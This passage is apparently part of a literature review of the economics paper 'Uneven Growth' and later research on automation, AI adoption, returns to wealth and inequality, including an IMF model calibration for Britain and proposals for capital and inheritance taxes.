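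Gomez and Gouin-Bonenfant start from the same fall in interest rates that Moll and colleagues had to reconcile with their model. A founder who needs money to expand sells shares in the company. When investors accept a lower return, they pay more for each share, so the founder gives up less of the company and gets rich faster. People who live off a diversified portfolio lose, because their wealth grows more slowly. Lower rates therefore increase inequality only if most of the richest people are founders.

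Gomez and Gouin-Bonenfant traced the financing of the 100 largest US fortunes. Over their lifetimes, the firms behind these fortunes took in more from shareholders than they paid out, by an average of 2.2 percent of their equity value a year. From these figures, they calculate that a permanent one-percentage-point fall in the required return raises the tail index of wealth by about 4.2 percent. The two-point fall between 1985 and 2015 would then account for roughly 40 percent of the increase in the index. About a third of the effect comes from cheaper debt, which Moll and colleagues also count in their measured returns. Gomez and Gouin-Bonenfant's model has a clear advantage over “Uneven Growth” in that it produces change relatively quickly, because some founders reach the top within a short time.

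Falling interest rates can also raise inequality without anyone accumulating more capital, by raising the price of assets the rich already own. *Financial and Total Wealth Inequality with Declining Interest Rates* shows that the top 10 percent's share of financial wealth fell from 70.4 percent in 1947 to 62.4 percent in 1983, as real interest rates climbed, and was back at 70.8 percent by 2019, after rates had fallen. Average real yields on ten-year bonds were 0.17 percent in the 1950s, 4.94 percent in the 1980s and 0.63 percent in the 2010s. Asset prices do not change in the model in "Uneven Growth", so it cannot capture this effect.

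The percentages from these studies can't be added up because they refer to different measures of inequality and different periods. The causes also overlap. For instance, a tax cut and a rise in markups both raise the after-tax return, and cheap borrowing makes a given return on capital worth more to an investor who uses debt.

In their conclusion, Moll and colleagues also raise an objection to the mechanism itself. In their model, total household saving does not depend on how wages are distributed. Ludwig Straub has proposed a model in which people with persistently high incomes save a larger share of their income. Automation shifts wages towards such people, so it would increase the supply of savings as well as the demand for capital. The return to wealth would then rise less than in “Uneven Growth”, and the capital stock would grow more, which would be better for wages.

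The effect on inequality is harder to predict. Lower returns slow the growth of fortunes, but if the rich save more out of each dollar, their wealth may still grow faster than everyone else's. Moll and colleagues accept that the outcome depends on which effect is stronger and leave the question to future research.

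## How later research used and disputed the paper

EconPapers' page on Lukasz Rachel, updated on 1 September 2026, lists 68 citations of the *Econometrica* version of "Uneven Growth", up from 41 at the end of May 2025. The database counts citations of the earlier working papers separately, so the total is probably higher.

Some later papers cite the article only in passing. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, list it among studies of automation's wider effects. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, credit it with linking automation to both income and wealth inequality. Other economists have adopted its model or its account of how fortunes grow. Its headline US figure matters much less in this later work, because the follow-up models use their own numbers.

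Restrepo's survey of the field, *Automation*, describes its subject as the impact of automation on labour markets, wages, factor shares and productivity. So even a co-author of "Uneven Growth" does not list the return to wealth among the main topics of automation research.

No economist seems to have published a full critique of "Uneven Growth". The most direct challenge is still Hubmer, Krusell and Smith's conclusion that tax changes did the most to raise US wealth inequality. Moll has objected that they take the extra return on risky assets as given, when automation may be one of its causes. If it is, their model excludes automation's effect on inequality through returns by assumption, so their results can't show that this effect is weak.

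### The same model applied to AI

The IMF working paper *AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025) follows "Uneven Growth" most closely. It calibrates the model to the United Kingdom and runs it once for routine automation between 1980 and 2014 and once for a future wave of AI.

Rockall and colleagues keep the 4.5 percent yearly risk of a dissipation shock, the 1 percent discount rate and the 30 percent cost saving per automated task from "Uneven Growth". They use British data for other inputs. Investors make up 10 percent of households instead of 6.6 percent, and the tail index starts at 0.46 instead of 0.54. The capital share rises by 5.5 percentage points, compared with 8.3 in the US calibration. Nobody knows how far AI will raise the capital share, so they assume another 5.5 points between 2014 and 2048.

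AI and routine automation differ most in whose work they can do. To measure exposure to AI, Rockall and colleagues use a 2021 index of how far AI applications overlap with the abilities each occupation requires. They count as exposed the highest-scoring occupations that together make up 30 percent of hours worked. About 60 percent of workers at the 90th income percentile are in such occupations, but only 15 percent at the 10th. Routine automation had the opposite pattern, with nearly half of the lowest-paid workers exposed and fewer than 20 percent of the highest-paid. Because the 30 percent threshold applies to both technologies, the comparison cannot show whether AI will affect more work than earlier machines did.

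The results below are changes between steady states. Gini coefficients measure inequality from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. One point in the table is 0.01 on that scale.

| Scenario | Capital share | Wage Gini | Wealth Gini | Output | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine automation | +5.5 points | +2.1 points | +6.9 points | +9.6% | +0.2% |
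| AI that only displaces workers | +5.5 | −1.7 | +7.2 | +10.6% | +0.2% |
| AI that also complements some workers | +5.5 | −0.2 | +7.2 | +10.6% | +0.2% |
| The same, with extra productivity gains | +5.5 | −0.2 | +7.2 | +12.2% | +1.6% |
| AI when firms choose how much to adopt | +10.2 | −3.9 | +13.7 | +20.7% | −0.5% |

In the second row, AI reduces wage inequality because it displaces well-paid workers, while productivity gains raise the wages of the low-paid. The highest earners still gain overall, since their capital income grows by more than their wages fall. Many well-paid jobs seem to complement AI, and when Rockall and colleagues give those jobs more weight in production, most of the fall in wage inequality disappears.

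In every row, the wealth Gini rises by about 1.3 points for each point added to the capital share, whoever loses work, because in the theory the return on wealth depends on the capital share of the whole economy. The predicted rise in wealth inequality therefore mostly reflects the assumed size of the shock. Rockall and colleagues apply the return channel to AI but do not test it.

The productivity gain is also largely assumed. A 30 percent saving on a further 5.5 percent of tasks raises productivity by only about 1.4 percent over 34 years. Output grows much more than that because households accumulate capital. The fourth row gives some idea of the effect of larger savings. The average wage rises by 1.6 percent, but inequality changes at least as much as before.

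In the last row, Rockall and colleagues drop the assumption that firms automate every task capital can do. In their version, adopting AI costs money, and firms save more by replacing a high-paid worker than a low-paid one. Firms therefore adopt much more AI than in the original model, and the wealth Gini rises nearly twice as much. The same extension barely changes the results for routine automation, partly because Rockall and colleagues fitted it to the same historical rise in the capital share. The larger effect for AI depends on their assumption that adoption costs fall by 80 percent, by analogy with the quality-adjusted price of industrial robots, which fell that much in Britain between 1980 and 2014.

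The exercise's wealth figures are hard to read as a forecast for two reasons. The model keeps the slow transition of the US version, so most of the extra concentration would come long after 2048. The survey sample of 28,588 workers also leaves out entrepreneurs and the self-employed, the people most likely to have earned rising returns.

Rockall and colleagues also use the extended model to study a 15 percent capital tax. After transfers, the tax lowers the wealth Gini by 3.7 points and the wage Gini by 3.4. But it cuts output by 26.9 percent, which is more than the gain from AI, and lowers the average wage by 11.8 percent. With routine automation, the losses from the same tax would have been little more than half as large. The model keeps the very elastic supply of capital assumed for the United States, so it probably overstates the losses if saving responds to returns as weakly as the European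 tax studies suggest.

### Who receives the income from AI

"Uneven Growth" assumes that income from automation goes to domestic investors and that they all face the same odds. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, calls the paper the "closest analytic antecedent" for the wealth side of the simulation, but changes both assumptions.

In Wossnig's simulation, fortunes still grow at random until a household dies and an entrant with little wealth replaces it. But some households now earn higher returns than others year after year, with a standard deviation of about five percentage points. Moll and colleagues had suggested that persistent differences like these could make top inequality change faster. Without redistribution, the wealth Gini settles at about 0.63 and the top 1 percent own about 24 percent of wealth. These results depend mainly on how widely returns differ between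 households. This fits the general idea that returns drive concentration, but Wossnig takes the differences from existing estimates, so the simulation is not evidence that automation raises the return on wealth.

The simulation also separates the competitive return on robots from a rent on AI's intellectual property, which equals roughly an eighth of output. A country that imports its AI, such as Britain, pays this rent abroad as a licence fee. Foreign owners gradually acquire about 70 percent of the capital stock, or almost all of it if the rent grows as AI spreads. Britain's wealth Gini could then rise less than Rockall and colleagues predict, while the country as a whole became poorer relative to AI's owners.

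Wossnig finds that a wealth tax lowers the Gini coefficient to about 0.15, whereas an income tax that pays for a universal basic income leaves it almost unchanged. Such a low figure calls for caution because the simulation values shares at book value and assumes that the economy always produces at capacity. Wossnig presents the results as conditional on those choices. A wealth tax on residents also can't reach the rent that goes abroad.

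In Bayraktar (2026), *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, a revision of *The Demand Externality of Automation*, owners of capital don't necessarily gain from automation, because it generates rents but also makes existing equipment obsolete. The model parallels "Uneven Growth" but does not extend it. It starts from Acemoglu and Restrepo's work on tasks and from standard models of households that save against income risk.

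In Bayraktar's adverse scenario, depreciation rises from 6 percent a year to about 18 percent at the level of automation that firms choose. Low-skilled workers also find it harder to move up, and few households own the rents. Consumption and the capital stock end up lower than without automation. Both rise in a second scenario, which has larger productivity gains, less obsolescence and broader ownership. A rough comparison with US data puts the current economy near the boundary between the two. Bayraktar chose the parameters for obsolescence and skill mobility to illustrate the scenarios and did not estimate them. The scenarios still show a limitation of "Uneven Growth", which holds depreciation at 5 percent however fast technology changes.

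Jackson and Kanik leave out capital accumulation and treat AI as something that workers produce. In their model, wages grow faster than GDP for workers who build AI, fall for those it replaces, and keep pace with GDP for other workers, such as doctors and teachers. Well-paid people can therefore fare very differently from one another, which Rockall and colleagues' averages by income percentile may hide.

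If a monopolist supplies the AI, adoption is slower and wages diverge less, but part of the gain becomes profit. At first the profit is too small to compensate the workers who lose, but it eventually becomes large enough. In Moll and colleagues' framework, this profit would act like a higher markup, raising the capital share and inequality at the top.

### Whether the supply of capital keeps up

In "Uneven Growth", the return on wealth stays high because households rebuild lost wealth only if the return makes saving worthwhile. Edhan and Hellman instead assume that people save a fixed fraction of each type of income. As income from machines and AI rises, their owners automatically save more, and that saving can pay for more machines and AI.

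Edhan and Hellman define "automation breakaway" as the point at which this saving covers all the investment that further automation needs, even if workers save nothing. Further automation can bring the economy closer to this point even if it reduces total output, provided it shifts enough income to the owners. A larger stock of AI lowers labour income if AI replaces workers easily, and raises it otherwise. Total labour income can also fall because fewer jobs remain, even as average pay in those jobs rises.

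If saving works this way, more capital becomes available without a lasting rise in the return. Straub's model, in which people with high incomes save more, has a similar implication. Edhan and Hellman also describe work by Ricardo Caballero in which saving rises with wealth and a shift towards capital income can sustain a permanently larger capital stock. The return channel would be weaker in such an economy, though wealth could still become more concentrated. Edhan and Hellman's paper is theoretical and does not estimate how much weaker the channel would be.

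According to Edhan and Hellman, Philip Bond and Lukas Kremens study access to returns, specifically how unequal financial frictions affect the distribution of income as automation nears completion.

### Returns and inheritance under full automation

The most extreme version of the public argument assumes that machines can do everything. In their essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. The essay builds on Piketty and does not mention Moll, Rachel or Restrepo, so its argument is similar to theirs but does not apply their model.

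Trammell and Patel think saving by the rich used to limit its own effect on inequality. More capital lowered the return and raised wages, because machines needed workers. Once machines no longer need them, that correction stops and nearly all income goes to capital. If everyone held the same mix of assets, the US income Gini would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75, the current Gini for wealth. But company shares will probably gain more than other capital, and they put the Gini for shares at well over 0.9. Inequality could then keep growing, because rich people tend to save more and can invest in private companies that are closed to others.

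The simple version of "Uneven Growth" reaches much the same conclusion as Trammell and Patel. Its tail index equals the net capital share, and as that share approaches one, the formula implies that all income goes to an ever smaller group. But with the paper's parameters and no growth, the return in that model cannot exceed 10 percent, whereas Trammell and Patel expect interest rates many times higher than 5 percent and use 100 percent as an illustration.

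Trammell and Patel also differ from Moll and colleagues on inheritance. They expect fortunes to last longer because trusts will stop heirs from spending them and new entrepreneurs will no longer displace established wealth. In the simple model of Moll and colleagues, making dissipation shocks rarer would not increase inequality, because the return would fall in proportion. Trammell and Patel's conclusion therefore requires returns to stay high however much capital people accumulate. That is plausible if machines can fully replace workers, but much less plausible if some essential work still needs people.

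Their main remedy is a progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries so that investors can't avoid it by moving their money. They particularly favour taxing large inheritances. About half of what people leave is money they did not live to spend, so such a tax should do less to discourage saving than other taxes on capital. After Tom Holden raised the point on X, they acknowledged that taxes on consumption could also equalise incomes after tax, though they think these would slow growth similarly. In January 2026 they added an exception for a flat consumption tax whose revenue is returned to everyone in equal payments. In a simple, fully automated economy, this tax would cause no inefficiency, but ownership of capital would still become completely concentrated.

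One reader commented on the essay that AI systems would probably end up owning most capital, because they would understand new kinds of assets better than human investors. In that case, higher returns would do little for the heirs of today's rich.

A milder concern about ownership appears in a July speech published by the Federal Reserve (2026). The speech discussed the concentrated ownership of AI companies as a source of income inequality and noted that the top tenth of US households hold 59 percent of wealth, while the bottom half hold less than 3 percent.

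### Rachel's later work

Rachel's two suggested next steps after "Uneven Growth" were to model how the inequality and uncertainty that technology creates feed back into the wider economy, and to design policies that soften the effects on distribution while preserving the overall gains. Other researchers have since worked on both. In Bayraktar's model, automation changes the risk to households' income, so they adjust their saving, which changes the capital stock. Rockall and colleagues made an early attempt at the second step with their capital tax.

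Rachel is still at University College London and became a research fellow at RFBerlin in October 2025. The RFBerlin profile *Lukasz Rachel* lists the impact of technology on inequality among Rachel's interests, along with economic growth, monetary and fiscal policy, and sanctions. The only newer paper in Rachel's EconPapers record, from 2023, is about price caps on non-renewable resources. Neither profile lists a paper by Rachel on AI, but the EconPapers record dates from April 2023 and doesn't cover later work.
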